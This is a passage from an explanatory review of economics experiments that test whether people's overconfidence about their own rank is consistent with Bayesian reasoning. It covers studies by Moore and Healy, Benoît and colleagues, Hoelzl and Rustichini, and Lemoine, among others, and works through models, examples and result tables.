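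Number the fifths from 1 at the bottom to 5 at the top, and take everyone who names fifth 4. Each of these drivers gives fifth 4 at least as much probability as any other fifth, so their average probability for fifth 4 is also at least as high as their average for any other. If the drivers are Bayesian, these averages match the group's actual make-up. At least as many of them must therefore belong in fifth 4 as in any other single fifth. Writing s(j | k) for the share of people naming fifth k who really belong in fifth j, the condition is

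s(k | k) ≥ s(j | k) for every j

Suppose thirty drivers place themselves in fifth 4, but six of them belong there and eight belong in fifth 2. Apart from sampling error, no Bayesian population could give these answers. Any answers that do meet the condition could come from a Bayesian population, because all the drivers who gave the same answer could have received the same signal. Their posterior would then match the make-up of their group, and the fifth they chose would be at least tied for the most likely.

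The condition is lenient. Even if the drivers' answers had nothing to do with their scores, every group would contain equal numbers from each fifth, and the data would barely pass. The data fail only if drivers from some other fifth name fifth k more often than the drivers who belong in it. This would happen if everyone below the top fifth named the fifth above their own, or if everyone above the bottom fifth named the fifth below, so a failure shows an error but not its direction.

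The drivers' answers failed the test. Burks and colleagues then tested the idea that people protect a flattering self-image by avoiding information that might spoil it. If so, drivers with optimistic beliefs should be less likely to look for more information about their skill, but the data contradicted this. Personality traits strongly affected the answers, in a pattern that fits a wish to impress others. Burks and colleagues note that this wish could work through biased judgment, deliberate lying or both. The drivers' answers may therefore be too high even if their private beliefs are not.

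### Forecasting wins against eleven others

Clark and Friesen found much less overconfidence when people forecast how often they would win. They describe the experiment in detail in an early version, Clark and Friesen (2003), *Rational Expectations of Own Performance*. In sessions of twelve, New Zealand students did two unfamiliar tasks. In one they moved from cell to cell on a spreadsheet to find the highest value, and in the other they decoded five-letter words. They played two sets of ten one-minute rounds at each task. After two practice rounds, they forecast how many rounds they would win in each set, and they could revise the second forecast after the first set.

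In the tournament sessions, which 144 students attended, the best five of the twelve participants won each round, so participants won an average of 4.17 of the ten rounds. If Bayesian participants forecast their expected wins, their forecasts must average 4.17, however hard the task is. The table gives the average forecasts, with an asterisk where the difference from 4.17 is significant at the 5% level.

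| Task | Order | First set | Second set, original forecast | Second set, revised forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the peak | Played first | 4.76* | 4.89* | 4.71* |
| Finding the peak | Played second | 3.61* | 3.75 | 3.97 |
| Decoding words | Played first | 3.61* | 3.96 | 3.97 |
| Decoding words | Played second | 3.75 | 3.96 | 4.21 |

Seven of the twelve averages pass, three are too high, and two are too low. Each row comes from 72 students, and an excess of about 0.6 of a round was enough to reach significance. Students in the second experiment by Benoît and colleagues overstated their chances by 17 percentage points, or 1.7 rounds out of ten, so an excess of that size would very likely have been detected here.

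A correct average can hide large individual errors. Even in the second set of the second task, some students misjudged their own result by as many as six rounds. Their errors canceled out because about as many students were too pessimistic as too optimistic.

Eight of the twelve tournament sessions gave students a small reward for accurate forecasts. A student lost 0.05 points for a forecast that was off by one round and earned 2 points for winning a round, so nobody had a reason to lose deliberately to match a low forecast. Clark and Friesen found that the reward did not make forecasts more accurate.

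Other students had to meet a fixed standard in each round, such as decoding two words, instead of beating their rivals. Half of their twelve average forecasts were too low, and only one was too high. These forecasts do not test placement, and a Bayesian group could make the same errors if nobody knew how quickly practice would improve everyone's results. The published version, Clark and Friesen (2009), *Overconfidence in Forecasts of Own Performance*, reports that accurate average forecasts and underconfidence were far more common than overconfidence.

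### Investing in one's own rank

Cheung and Johnstone wanted to infer beliefs from how people invest money, without asking for a probability. They had 120 students at the University of Sydney add two-digit numbers for five minutes, first in a trial and later in a main round. Before the main round, each student decided what share of her earnings from that round to invest.

The return depended on whether the student finished in the top half of a group of four. If she did, each dollar invested became $3 with probability p and stayed $1 otherwise, so she couldn't lose. If she didn't, each dollar stayed $1 with probability p and became nothing otherwise, so she couldn't gain. A student who was sure of finishing in the top half would invest even if p was low. Each student made this choice for nine values of p, and made nine similar choices in which her rank played no part. Cheung and Johnstone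 used the second set to measure how willing she was to take risks, then calculated which belief about her rank best explained her choices in the first.

They also varied what students learned from the trial. Forty students saw only their own score. Another forty also saw their rank among the twenty or so people in the session, and the last forty saw their rank in their group of four as well.

Across all 120 students, the inferred chances of finishing in the top half averaged 53% or 54%, depending on how the calculation treated attitudes to risk, and neither figure differs significantly from 50%. Students who saw only their own score were significantly overconfident on average in two of the three versions of the calculation (p = 0.036 and 0.007), but not in the third (p = 0.11). The average for students who learned their rank did not differ significantly from 50% in any version. The results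 followed the same pattern when Cheung and Johnstone asked students for their chances without paying them for accuracy.

With forty people in each group, these passes are weak evidence. The inferred beliefs varied so much between students (a standard deviation of about 0.38) that a group's average had to be about 12 percentage points from 50% to be statistically significant.

Cheung and Johnstone also compared students' implied confidence with their actual results. In one version of the calculation, twenty of the forty students who saw only their score acted as if they were at least 81% sure of finishing in the top half, and twelve of them finished there. Among the forty who had the most feedback, eleven acted as if they were practically certain of the top half, but two of them did not finish there. Another twelve acted as if their chance was below 6%, but four did.

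These failures should be interpreted with some caution. Cheung and Johnstone looked for the largest group at each end that failed the test, which finds more failures than using a threshold fixed in advance. Estimating a belief from a few choices also introduces errors, which may make a fairly confident student appear certain. When students stated their chances directly, those chances were less extreme and failed the test far less often.

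### Passes and failures side by side

The table adds the two experiments by Benoît and colleagues and the trivia quizzes of Moore and Healy. Benoît and colleagues count the quizzes as an adequate test that found no general overplacement.

| Study | Task and difficulty | Form of the question | Incentive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benoît and colleagues, first experiment | Easy puzzles | Choices between bets on rank and random draws | $10 prize | Passes three tests, fails one hit-rate test |
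| Benoît and colleagues, second experiment | Easy puzzles | Exact chance of the top half | $10 prize | Fails, too high |
| Merkle and Weber, first experiment | Everyday abilities and a health risk, no test | Probability of each tenth or quarter | None | Fails, too high for three abilities and too low for programming |
| Merkle and Weber, second experiment | Four mental tests | Probability of each tenth | Pay for accuracy | Fails, too high |
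| Burks and colleagues | Two cognitive tests | Most likely fifth | Reward for a correct answer | Fails |
| Clark and Friesen, tournaments | Two unfamiliar tasks | Number of wins in ten rounds | Small pay for accuracy in most sessions | Seven of twelve averages pass, three too high, two too low |
| Moore and Healy | Trivia, from easy to very hard | Probability of each score, for oneself and another person | Pay for accuracy | Too high on easy quizzes, too low on hard ones |
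| Cheung and Johnstone | Adding numbers | Investments that pay according to rank | Own earnings | Average too high with least feedback, passes with more |

Payment doesn't distinguish the experiments in which people passed the test from those in which they failed. People failed with and without payment, and Clark and Friesen found no difference when they compared the two directly. The form of the question doesn't either, since people failed whether they gave exact chances, full sets of probabilities or a single fifth.

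Task difficulty fits the results better. The answers were too high for easy puzzles and easy trivia, and too low for programming and hard trivia. Difficulty may also explain the difference between Clark and Friesen's two tasks. Among students who had to meet a fixed standard, those who started with the spreadsheet expected to win 3.8 of the first ten rounds, and those who started with decoding expected 2.6. Decoding looked harder, although both groups won about three. In the tournaments, students who started with the spreadsheet placed themselves too high, and those who started with decoding placed themselves too low. But the studies share no scale of difficulty, so we can't tell whether Merkle and Weber's mental tests or Cheung and Johnstone's additions count as easy.

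Feedback about rank also fits some of the results. Merkle and Weber's students judged themselves without learning how others had scored, and they failed the test. Cheung and Johnstone's students passed on average once they knew their rank in the trial, and two of Clark and Friesen's averages that started too low became accurate after ten rounds of wins and losses. However, the students who began with the spreadsheet task were still too optimistic after the same ten rounds. In the first experiment by Benoît and colleagues, showing people a chart of others' earlier scores made no difference, though the chart didn't tell them their own rank.

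Experiments from six teams are too few to tell whether difficulty or feedback explains the different results, because the experiments also differ in their participants, the pay and the question participants answered. Only Cheung and Johnstone gave separate groups different amounts of feedback about rank, and they used a single task.

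## Allowing for a task whose difficulty people do not know

The share limit, the hit rate and the average condition all assume that people know how well others do at the task. Someone who has just taken an unfamiliar quiz usually doesn't know this. If she thinks she got nine questions out of ten right, she may be good at quizzes, or the quiz may have been easy for everyone. In Moore and Healy's Bayesian model of this problem, people who reason correctly underestimate their scores on an unexpectedly easy quiz but also overplace themselves.

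### Dividing the credit for a good score

A person's score in the model is the sum of two parts:

X = S + L

S is the average score on the quiz, which measures how easy it is for everyone. L is the person's own part, meaning her skill or luck relative to others. Nobody knows S beforehand, and people's prior for it is a normal distribution with mean m and variance σS². L is also normal, with mean 0 and variance σL², so nobody starts out expecting to beat the others. After the quiz, but before anyone marks it, the person has a feeling about how it went. This is her signal:

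Y = X + E

E is noise, with mean 0 and variance σE².

Suppose her signal turns out to be y. The surprise, y − m, may come from the quiz, from her or from the noise. When ability and noise had equal variances, Ben had to split his signal equally between them. With unequal variances, Bayes' rule gives each source a share of the surprise in proportion to its variance. Writing T for the total, σS² + σL² + σE², she should expect these scores:

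expected own score = m + [(σS² + σL²) / T] × (y − m)

expected score of others = m + [σS² / T] × (y − m)

Her own score depends on both the quiz and her own part, so her estimate of it uses both shares. Her feeling about the quiz contains no information about anyone else's L, so her estimate of other people's scores uses only the quiz's share. The prior keeps the remaining weight, which is σE²/T for her own score and (σL² + σE²)/T for the scores of others. Her guess about others therefore stays closer to what she expected before the quiz than her guess about herself does.

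Suppose Dina expects an average score of 5, with variances of 4 for the quiz, 4 for the person and 2 for the noise. She scores 9, and her signal is also 9. The signal is 4 points higher than she expected, and she attributes 1.6 of those points to the quiz, 1.6 to herself and 0.8 to noise. She therefore expects a score of 8.2 for herself and 6.6 for others. If the quiz was so easy that the average score was 9, she has underestimated her own score by 0.8 points and thinks she is 1.6 points ahead of others, who did just as well on average.

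The errors reverse on a hard quiz. If Dina and everyone else score 1 and her signal is 1, she expects 1.8 for herself and 3.4 for others. She overestimates her own score by 0.8 and thinks she scored 1.6 points below the others.

The article by Moore and Healy prints a different weight on the prior for one's own score, (σL² + σE²)/T, which is the weight for other people's scores. It can't be right for one's own score because it stays above zero even when there is no noise, and, as Moore and Healy point out, a person who knows her score exactly should report it. With the printed weight, Dina would expect 6.6 for herself as well as for others, and the overplacement would disappear.

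### Smokers and new drivers

The model may settle an old argument about smokers. Moore and Healy cite Viscusi, who found that smokers overestimate their chance of getting lung cancer, and Slovic, who found that smokers think they are at less risk than other smokers. Lung cancer is rare even among smokers, so they guess too high, as people do on a hard quiz. If smokers know more about their own habits than about other people's, they will overestimate other smokers' risk even more than their own.

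Moore and Healy apply the same reasoning to driving, which is hard for beginners and easy for most people later. They cite evidence that beginners think they are worse than average, whereas Svenson's experienced drivers thought they were better.

### Eighteen quizzes

The trivia guesses that appeared earlier came from 82 students in a test of this model. Moore and Healy recruited them under the title "Tons o' Trivia", which might have attracted people who think they are good at trivia. The quizzes covered six topics, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each. Their order was random, except that every block of three contained one of each difficulty. In paid rounds, a student earned up to $25 per quiz, depending on her rank among those who had already taken it.

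Students guessed their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant before and after the quiz. They then marked their own answers and guessed the other person's score a third time. At the end of the round, they learned the other person's score and their own percentile rank.

For each set of eleven probabilities, Moore and Healy paid students using a *quadratic scoring rule*. The payment was $1, plus $2 times the probability the student had given to the true score, minus the sum of the squares of all eleven probabilities. A student who was certain and right got $2, and one who was certain and wrong got nothing. Suppose a student thinks she has a 70% chance of scoring 7 and a 30% chance of scoring 8. If she reports those probabilities, she can expect to earn $1.58, compared with $1.40 if she claims to be sure of the 7.

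Moore and Healy, in *Bayesian Overconfidence*, a shorter account of the experiment, list the average guesses at each stage.

| | Easy quizzes | Medium quizzes | Hard quizzes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score, guessed before the quiz | 5.16 | 5.30 | 5.63 |
| Own score, guessed after the quiz | 8.64 | 5.93 | 1.50 |
| Own actual score | 8.86 | 5.92 | 0.71 |
| Other person's score, guessed before the quiz | 5.15 | 5.34 | 5.58 |
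| Other person's score, guessed after the quiz | 8.26 | 6.15 | 2.95 |
| Other person's score, guessed after marking one's own quiz | 8.50 | 6.21 | 2.35 |

Before the quizzes, the students expected the same score for themselves as for the other person, an average of 5.36. Their actual scores across all the quizzes averaged about 5.2, so as a group they had a realistic idea of how hard the quizzes were overall, but they didn't know how hard the next one would be.

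After taking the quizzes, students on average underestimated their scores and overplaced themselves on easy quizzes, and did the reverse on hard ones, as the model predicts. On medium quizzes, average overestimation was 0.01 of a point and average overplacement was 0.04. Those quizzes were about as hard as the students had expected, so the students had little surprise to misattribute.

The model fits the size of the errors less well. In the model, guesses shrink from the true score toward the prior by the same fraction of the distance on every quiz. The students' guesses about their own scores shrank by about 16% on hard quizzes but only 6% on easy ones. Moore and Healy suggest that people know more about their results on easy quizzes. Anyone who can name the capital of the United States knows that the answer is right, but someone guessing which album has sold the most copies may have no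 idea whether the guess is right. The noise would then be larger on hard quizzes.

The third guess about the other person provides a further check. Once Dina knows for certain that she scored 9, she can no longer attribute any of her surprise to noise, only half to the quiz and half to herself. She expects others to score 7, so her imagined lead grows from 1.6 to 2 points. On hard quizzes the students' guesses changed in this way, and their imagined deficit grew from about 1.45 points to about 1.65. On easy quizzes their imagined lead stayed the same, at just under 0.4 points.

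Moore and Healy also estimated that, for each extra point a student scored, she guessed on average 0.86 points higher for herself and 0.31 points higher for the other person, as one would expect if people know more about themselves. Her guess about the other person also rose by 0.35 points for each extra point in the quiz's average score, even after allowing for her own score. Students apparently judged the difficulty from the questions as well as from their own performance. This extra information, which the basic model leaves out, should make misplacement smaller.

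None of this shows that the students weighed the evidence correctly. Moore and Healy don't think people are perfect Bayesians, and their predictions require only that people's guesses fall between the prior and the new evidence. A student who always adjusted her guesses too little or too much would still err in the same direction as one who weighed the evidence correctly, as long as her guesses stayed between the two.

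### Being too sure

The model doesn't explain overprecision. The ranges that held about 90% of each student's probability covered 3.11 of the eleven possible scores on average. After the quiz, they contained the true score 85.6% of the time, which was much more often than before it but still not often enough.

The students' certainty was related to their other errors in a way that fits the model. Students with wider ranges for their own scores underestimated themselves more on easy quizzes (a correlation of 0.45) and overestimated themselves more on hard ones (0.47). Students who were less sure of the other person's score also misplaced themselves more, in the direction the model predicts for each difficulty. People who know that their information is poor should rely more on their prior, which misleads them when a quiz is unusually easy or hard.

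Moore and Healy conclude that overprecision reduces both overestimation and overplacement. In the model, whether it does depends on what people are too sure about. If Dina thinks the variance of the noise is 1 when it is really 2, she expects a score of about 8.6 for herself and 6.8 for others. She underestimates her score by less, but the lead she expects over others grows from 1.6 to 1.8.

### What practice changed

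The students got feedback after every quiz, but their errors persisted. They overestimated their scores on hard quizzes by 1.15 points in the first block and 0.63 in the last. Most of that improvement came right after the first block, and Moore and Healy found no steady trend. Average overplacement on hard quizzes was −1.46 in the first block and −1.39 in the last.

Moore and Healy had expected this, because Bayesian reasoning leaves little room for improvement. Dina can't place herself more accurately on the next quiz if its difficulty is as uncertain as the last one's. But the quizzes were of three distinct kinds, with average scores near 9, 6 and 1. By the sixth block, a student had taken five hard quizzes and seen how badly another participant did on each. A Bayesian student who then found herself guessing at nearly every question should have recognized the kind of quiz and expected others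 to score about 1 too. The lasting underplacement on hard quizzes is therefore easier to explain if people learn slowly than if they reason perfectly.

### Judging one quiz alone

A whole population can make Dina's mistake. The table lists the average results for a large population with her prior and variances. The last column shows the chance people would give themselves, on average, of being in the top half.

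| Average score on the quiz | Average guess of own score | Average guess of others' scores | Average stated chance of top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 19% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 33% |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 50% |
| 7 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 67% |
| 9 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 81% |

On the easiest quiz in the table, 95% of people expect to do better than the others. About 71% think they have at least an even chance of being in the top 30%. This is above the 60% limit on that share, so the population also fails the two stricter tests, even though everyone in it has followed Bayes' rule from a correct prior.

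The calibration that the tests rely on still holds, but only across all the quizzes people might have taken. Easy and hard quizzes are equally likely under this prior, so the average stated chance over all of them is 50%. Benoît and colleagues acknowledge that if a researcher runs one easy quiz and requires an average of 50% on it, the researcher is mistaken, not the participants.

More participants wouldn't help, because they all take the same quiz. If it happens to be easier or harder than they expected, they all face the same surprise, so the researcher still has a sample of one quiz.

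This matters for the two experiments by Benoît and colleagues because both used easy quizzes. In the second, students gave themselves an average chance of 67.2% of finishing in the top half. The table shows almost the same figure for a quiz with an average score of 7, which is only two points, or one standard deviation of people's prior, easier than they expected.

The practice scores in that experiment also suggest that students misjudged the difficulty. The average student got 3.9 of the five practice questions right, so the 22 students who got four right were about average. They gave themselves a 69% chance of finishing in the top half, and 41% of them did. A student who doesn't know how others did could easily think four out of five was a good result.

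Benoît and colleagues tried to keep participants from misjudging the task's difficulty by telling them how earlier groups had scored. In the first experiment, though, only half saw the chart of earlier scores, and it made no difference to their bets. Either surprise about the difficulty wasn't driving the bets, or people paid little attention to the chart. Giving hard quizzes to the same kind of students would help separate the two explanations. If the students placed themselves too high on those as well, misjudged difficulty could not be the cause.

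The trivia experiment came close to this design because it had equal numbers of easy, medium and hard quizzes. Averaged over all eighteen quizzes, overplacement was about −0.3 of a point, meaning the students placed themselves slightly too low.

### Quizzes that measure ability badly

Looking at only one quiz can also mislead a researcher when quizzes differ in how well they measure ability, as with the badly designed logic test.

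Suppose half of all quizzes rank people perfectly by ability and the other half rank them at random. Everyone knows this, and knows whether their own ability is in the top or bottom half of the population, but nobody can tell in advance which kind of quiz they will get. People in the top half by ability should state a 75% chance of finishing in the top half on the quiz, because they are certain to do so on the first kind of quiz and have an even chance on the second. People in the bottom half should state 25%.

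The abler people state a 75% chance of finishing in the top half. On a good quiz all of them do, and a researcher might call them underconfident. On a random quiz only 50% do, so they fail the hit-rate test. The two results average 75%, so people's stated chances were right.

The average condition holds on both quizzes, since half of the people say 75% and half say 25%. Burks and colleagues' test of truck drivers compares answers with actual scores. Benoît and colleagues warn that the test has the same weakness as the hit rate.

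### Does the difficulty have to be unknown?

Benoît and Dubra think that apparent overconfidence can arise without people being surprised by how easy a task is. In their model, everyone knows the distribution of skill in the population, an assumption they chose partly because it makes the result harder to get. An easy test can still lead most people to rank themselves above the median, because most people pass it and passing is weak evidence of high skill. In Moore and Healy's model, by contrast, a quiz that everyone knows to be easy produces no misplacement on average, because nobody mistakes the ease of the questions for her own ability.

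The two models rely on different kinds of uncertainty. Benoît and Dubra's model requires people to be unsure of their own ability. If everyone knew their own score and the distribution of scores, everyone would place themselves correctly. In Moore and Healy's model, knowing one's own score exactly makes misplacement worse, as it did for Dina, and misplacement disappears when people learn how the others did.

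The evidence supports both. Most of Hoelzl and Rustichini's participants bet on themselves when they knew the test was easy and on a die roll when they knew it was difficult, at least when real money was at stake. In the trivia experiment, students who had just marked their own hard quizzes still expected others to score 2.35, when the actual average was below 1. They already knew their own scores, so uncertainty about those scores can't explain the overestimate.

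People's percentile estimates can show whether an explanation must allow for unknown difficulty. If Bayesians know how hard a task is, most of them can still rank themselves above the median, but their estimates must average 50 if each person reports their expected percentile. Kruger's students gave themselves a mean percentile of 26.5 for juggling. An unexpectedly hard task could push the mean that low, even if every student reported their expected percentile.

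It is unclear whether juggling is unexpectedly hard. Most people surely know that most others can't juggle, and this knowledge removes the effect. Still, Grieco and Hogarth describe juggling as an unfamiliar and therefore hard task, and students who have never tried it may have little idea how many of their classmates can do it. It is also unclear whether driving is unexpectedly easy, because Svenson's drivers had every chance to notice that other people also get home safely.

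### When learning doesn't remove the error

With enough feedback about themselves and others, Dina and people like her would eventually judge both correctly. *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians* (Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel, 2017) studies how people learn about their ability while a task becomes harder. In the experiment, 410 participants in Paris and Montreal solved anagrams for up to fifteen rounds. After nine easy training rounds, those who had passed could stop with €10 or go on to a harder level. Success there paid €14, with a further chance to go for €26, and failure paid €4.

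Participants stated their chance of passing each level before they started, after four rounds, and again after the training level if they chose to go on. They were underconfident about the easy level and overconfident about the hard ones. Less able participants lost confidence during the first rounds but regained it after struggling through the training level.

Of the 137 participants in the slowest third, 102 passed the training level, and about 55 of these went on to the next level, which five passed. Even if all five had then won the €26, the 55 would have averaged about €6 each, less than the €10 each could have had by stopping.

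Surprise could account for part of this, since no participant had yet tried the harder level, which was a sharp step up for some and a gentler one for others. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues prefer a different explanation, in which people are "intuitive Bayesians" who update on evidence by Bayes' rule but, when they doubt a belief, also imagine its opposite and treat what they imagine as evidence. Someone who expects to pass an easy level thinks of ways to fail and becomes less sure, while someone who expects to fail a hard level thinks of ways to succeed and becomes more hopeful. This explains errors that people make before they have any experience of the task, but it assumes that they depart from Bayes' rule, because an imagined failure is not a signal of ability.

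Lemoine (2024), in *Rationally misplaced confidence*, shows that average beliefs can drift away from the truth even if people interpret every signal correctly. This happens because people who think they have high ability try harder, and effort changes how much they learn from their results. In the model, a result is effort times ability, plus luck. Dividing the result by effort gives a signal of ability that luck affects less the harder the person tried.

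In Lemoine's numerical example, everyone has an ability of 20, but nobody knows this. Each person's prior has a mean of 20 and a variance of 16. They all start with an effort of 1, which gives a signal whose noise also has a variance of 16. One person is lucky and another is unlucky.

| | Lucky | Unlucky | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | 24 | 16 | 20 |
| Belief after the first signal | 22 | 18 | 20 |
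| Effort in the next period | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Weight on the next signal | 38% | 29% | |
| Belief if the next signal is 20 | 21.2 | 18.6 | 19.9 |

The lucky person tries harder, gets a clearer signal and corrects more of the error than the unlucky person, who is discouraged, tries less and so learns less. On average, the two end up slightly underconfident. In Lemoine's simulation of a million people, the average error was largest in the fourth period. It was still 78% of that maximum in the tenth period and 12% in the hundredth.

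The error changes direction if trying harder makes results much noisier, as when the weather affects a runner's results more at full effort. Confident people then learn more slowly than discouraged people, and the average belief ends up too high. Lemoine suggests that a manager could produce this overconfidence on purpose by giving detailed feedback after weak efforts and vague feedback after strong ones. Even employees who knew about the policy could do no better than to update on the feedback they received.

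Lemoine's result is consistent with the rule that a Bayesian population's beliefs average to the truth, because that rule requires the prior to match the real distribution of ability. In the example, people's prior has the right mean but allows for a wide range of abilities, even though everyone has the same ability. Lemoine shows that the error in the second period disappears if the variance of the prior equals the real variance of ability, and reverses if abilities vary more than people think.

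Lemoine relates the model to Hoffman and Burks's study of long-haul truckers, who on average overestimated how many miles they would drive the following week and whose predictions improved only slowly. If the truckers began with accurate beliefs, the model could explain this only if their results were noisier when they tried harder. Hoffman and Burks did not measure effort, so their data can't be used to test this.

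## Checking that a bet reveals a belief

People lose nothing by exaggerating on a questionnaire, and their answers don't show how sure they are. Economists therefore began to offer participants a choice between betting on their own performance and entering a random draw for the same prize. This choice reveals people's beliefs only under certain conditions.

Suppose a student thinks she has a probability μ of finishing in the top half on a quiz. She can take a bet that pays a prize if she does, or a draw that pays the same prize with probability q. If the prize is worth U to her and winning nothing is worth 0, the bet is worth μU and the draw is worth qU. She should take the bet whenever μ is greater than q. U cancels out, so her attitude to risk doesn't matter.

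Attitudes to risk do matter if a researcher asks how much guaranteed money a person would accept in place of the bet, because cautious people accept less. *How do risk attitudes affect measured confidence?* (Murad, Sefton and Starmer, 2014) compared that method with people's unpaid reports of their own performance. The self-reports showed the usual underconfidence on easy tasks and overconfidence on hard ones, while the paid method showed underconfidence in general.

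U cancels only if the student values the prize equally however she wins it. Her choice will misrepresent her belief if she would rather win by skill than by luck, dislikes bets with unknown odds, or takes the bet to look capable. She also has to understand what she is choosing.

### A vote between a test and a die

In *Overconfident*, Hoelzl and Rustichini (2005) had small groups vote on whether a vocabulary test or a die roll would decide who got a bonus. The majority's choice applied to the whole group. Everyone then took the test and rolled the die without knowing which one would count, so nobody could avoid the effort of the test by voting for the die.

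The test was either easy or difficult and the bonus either real or imaginary, which made four conditions. Participants had to fill two gaps in the definition of each of twenty words, and they averaged about 16 correct answers on the easy test and 7 on the difficult one. A majority voted for the test in three of the conditions, but only 39% did when the test was difficult and the money was real. Hoelzl and Rustichini interpreted the switch as a change from overconfidence to underconfidence.

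The participants' own forecasts cast doubt on this interpretation, because their votes did not closely follow what they thought of their rank. When the test was easy and the money real, 63% voted for the test, but at most 47% expected to score above their group's average in any of the four conditions. When the test was difficult and the money real, people who expected to beat the average were not significantly more likely to vote for the test than people who didn't.

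Even if it had, the size of the majority could not have shown true overconfidence or underconfidence, for the same reason as with the nine native speakers in the waiting room. If the 39% who voted for the difficult test gave themselves a 65% chance of winning the bonus and the other 61% gave themselves about 40%, the average would be the correct 50%.

Benoît and Dubra proposed fixing the design by paying only the top 30% on the test, or by raising the lottery's chance of winning to 60%. In the first version, at most 60% of a rational population would choose the test, and Benoît and Dubra doubted that real participants would exceed that limit. When Benoît, Dubra and Moore later ran that version with individual bets, 51.9% chose the test. A similar change can detect underconfidence. If more than five-sixths of a large group preferred a 40% draw to a bet on finishing in the top half, the whole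 group's estimates of their own chances would average less than 50%, even if everyone else were certain of success.

### The same vote with a different lottery

Protte suspected that the die attracted votes for reasons unrelated to confidence. The test always rewards exactly half of the group, so when one person wins the bonus, someone else misses out on it. With the die, each person wins or loses independently. In a group of ten, exactly five people win only about a quarter of the time, and all ten can win. A generous person might therefore vote for the die even if she expects to do well on the test.

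To find out, Protte repeated the condition that had a difficult test and real money. The experiment ran online in late 2024, with German speakers in groups of a hundred. One group voted between the test and a lottery modeled on the die, and the other between the test and a lottery that drew exactly fifty winners. The test had twenty word analogies with thirty seconds for each, because participants at home could have looked up vocabulary.

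The change of lottery made no detectable difference. After exclusions, 74.4% voted for the test over the die-like lottery, and 71.7% voted for it over the lottery with fifty winners. The 74.4% comes from a second sample, which Protte recruited because the first sample for that condition was 70% men, and men voted for the test more often than women. In the first sample, 65.5% voted for the test. The result is therefore less uniform than "nearly three-fourths" suggests, but all three figures are far above the original 39%.

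The lottery therefore doesn't explain the original result, but the experiment doesn't show what caused it. Participants got 12.8 of the twenty analogies right on average, so the test was harder than the original easy one and easier than the original difficult one. They were also older than the original participants, took part online and competed in much larger groups.

The forecasts matched the votes better than in the original experiment. The test got votes from 87% of the people who expected to beat the group's average and 41% of those who didn't. Some of the 41% expected to score exactly the average, which gave them no clear reason to prefer either option, but others seem to have voted for the test despite expecting to score below average.

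Protte asked everyone to explain their vote right after casting it, then sorted the answers into groups.

| Main reason | Test voters (192) | Lottery voters (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in their ability, or lack of it | 35% | 26% |
| How the sample questions went | 15% | 31% |
| Fairness | 26% | 22% |
| Wanting the result to depend on themselves | 17% | 0% |

Fairness led some people to vote for the test, because they thought knowledge deserved a reward, and others to vote for the lottery, because they thought everyone should have an equal chance. One test voter did not expect to be among the fifty winners but voted for the test on principle. About four in ten test voters gave fairness or control as their reason, and neither reason depends on how they expected to rank.

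The scores are more informative than the size of the majority that voted for the test. The hit-rate condition requires at least half of the test voters to finish in the top half. Counting those exactly at the median, 64% did, so they meet the condition, even though the size of the majority looks like overconfidence.

### Liking to bet on oneself

Psychologists call the wish to have an outcome depend on oneself a preference for control. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, measured it by having people choose between a bet on their own answer to a quiz question and a bet on a partner's answer to a different question. If participants had cared only about money, their stated beliefs would have led them to bet on themselves in 56.4% of the choices, but they did so in 64.9%. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of the expected winnings to keep control.

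An early version, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), *The Control Premium*, describes the design in detail. Students previewed each question for fifteen seconds and stated the chance that they, or their partner, would answer it correctly. They then made ten choices between bets worth $20, seeing only the two probabilities they had stated. In this version, participants bet on themselves in 59.9% of the choices, while their stated beliefs implied 56.3%. The gap was larger when the two probabilities were within ten points of each other (65.8% against an implied 53.8%), as one would expect if people will give up only a little of their expected winnings for control.

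Most participants behaved as if they would accept worse odds, up to a fixed limit, to have control. Owens and colleagues measured each person's limit as the disadvantage at which they stopped betting on themselves. The average was three or six percentage points, depending on how the analysis handled people who never bet against the odds. On a $20 bet, that is $0.62 or $1.19.

These figures probably understate the preference for control, because Owens and colleagues measured beliefs with probability matching, in which a person bets on either her own performance or a random draw. Someone who likes control therefore has a reason to overstate her chance of success. Suppose a student thinks she has a 50% chance of answering her question correctly but states 59%, and thinks her partner has a 55% chance. If she bets on herself, she seems to be following the odds, but she has accepted a chance of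 winning that she thinks is five percentage points lower in order to keep control.

### Putting skill on both sides

To separate the wish for control from the belief, Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli changed what happens when the random number is higher than the stated chance. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* reports their experiment with 610 students in Amsterdam and Munich. The students first tried to reproduce ten strings of numbers shown briefly on a screen, and learned how many they got right. They then saw three sample questions for a logic quiz, learned the median score of earlier participants, and stated their chance of finishing in the top half.

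In both groups, the prize was a ticket with a 30% chance of winning €20. Half of the students faced ordinary probability matching, in which they could win a ticket through the quiz or through a draw. For the other half, the ticket from the draw paid only if the student had also succeeded on a randomly chosen string. For example, a student who had reproduced six strings out of ten got a ticket that paid with probability 50% after a success, which gives the same overall chance of 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. In this second group, a student could win only by having done something well, so overstating her chance in the quiz no longer gave her more control.

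The average stated chance was 64.2% with ordinary matching and 54.5% when both options depended on skill. A Bayesian population should average 50%, so ordinary matching showed an excess of 14.2 percentage points, and making both options depend on skill removed 9.7 of them. Benoît and colleagues conclude that at least 68% of the apparent overconfidence was deliberate exaggeration. In their model, the liking for control raises stated chances by about 18%, so someone who believes 50% states 59%.

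The estimate assumes that winning through the strings gives people the same feeling of control as winning through the quiz. The markup for the quiz is larger than 18% if the strings give less of that feeling, and smaller if they give more. The second method is also more complicated, although students in both groups had to answer five questions about the rules correctly before they could continue.

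If the 18% carries over to other experiments, it raises the limit on how many people in a rational population could bet on themselves. A person would bet on herself against a 50% draw if she thought she had at least a 42% chance, since 0.42 × 1.18 is about 0.5. The share who could rationally bet on finishing in the top 30% would then rise from 60% to 71%, and the share who could bet on the top half against a 60% draw would rise from 83% to 98%. In the original vote, people who knew nothing about their own ability would have no financial reason to prefer either option, but even a slight liking for control would make them all vote for the test.

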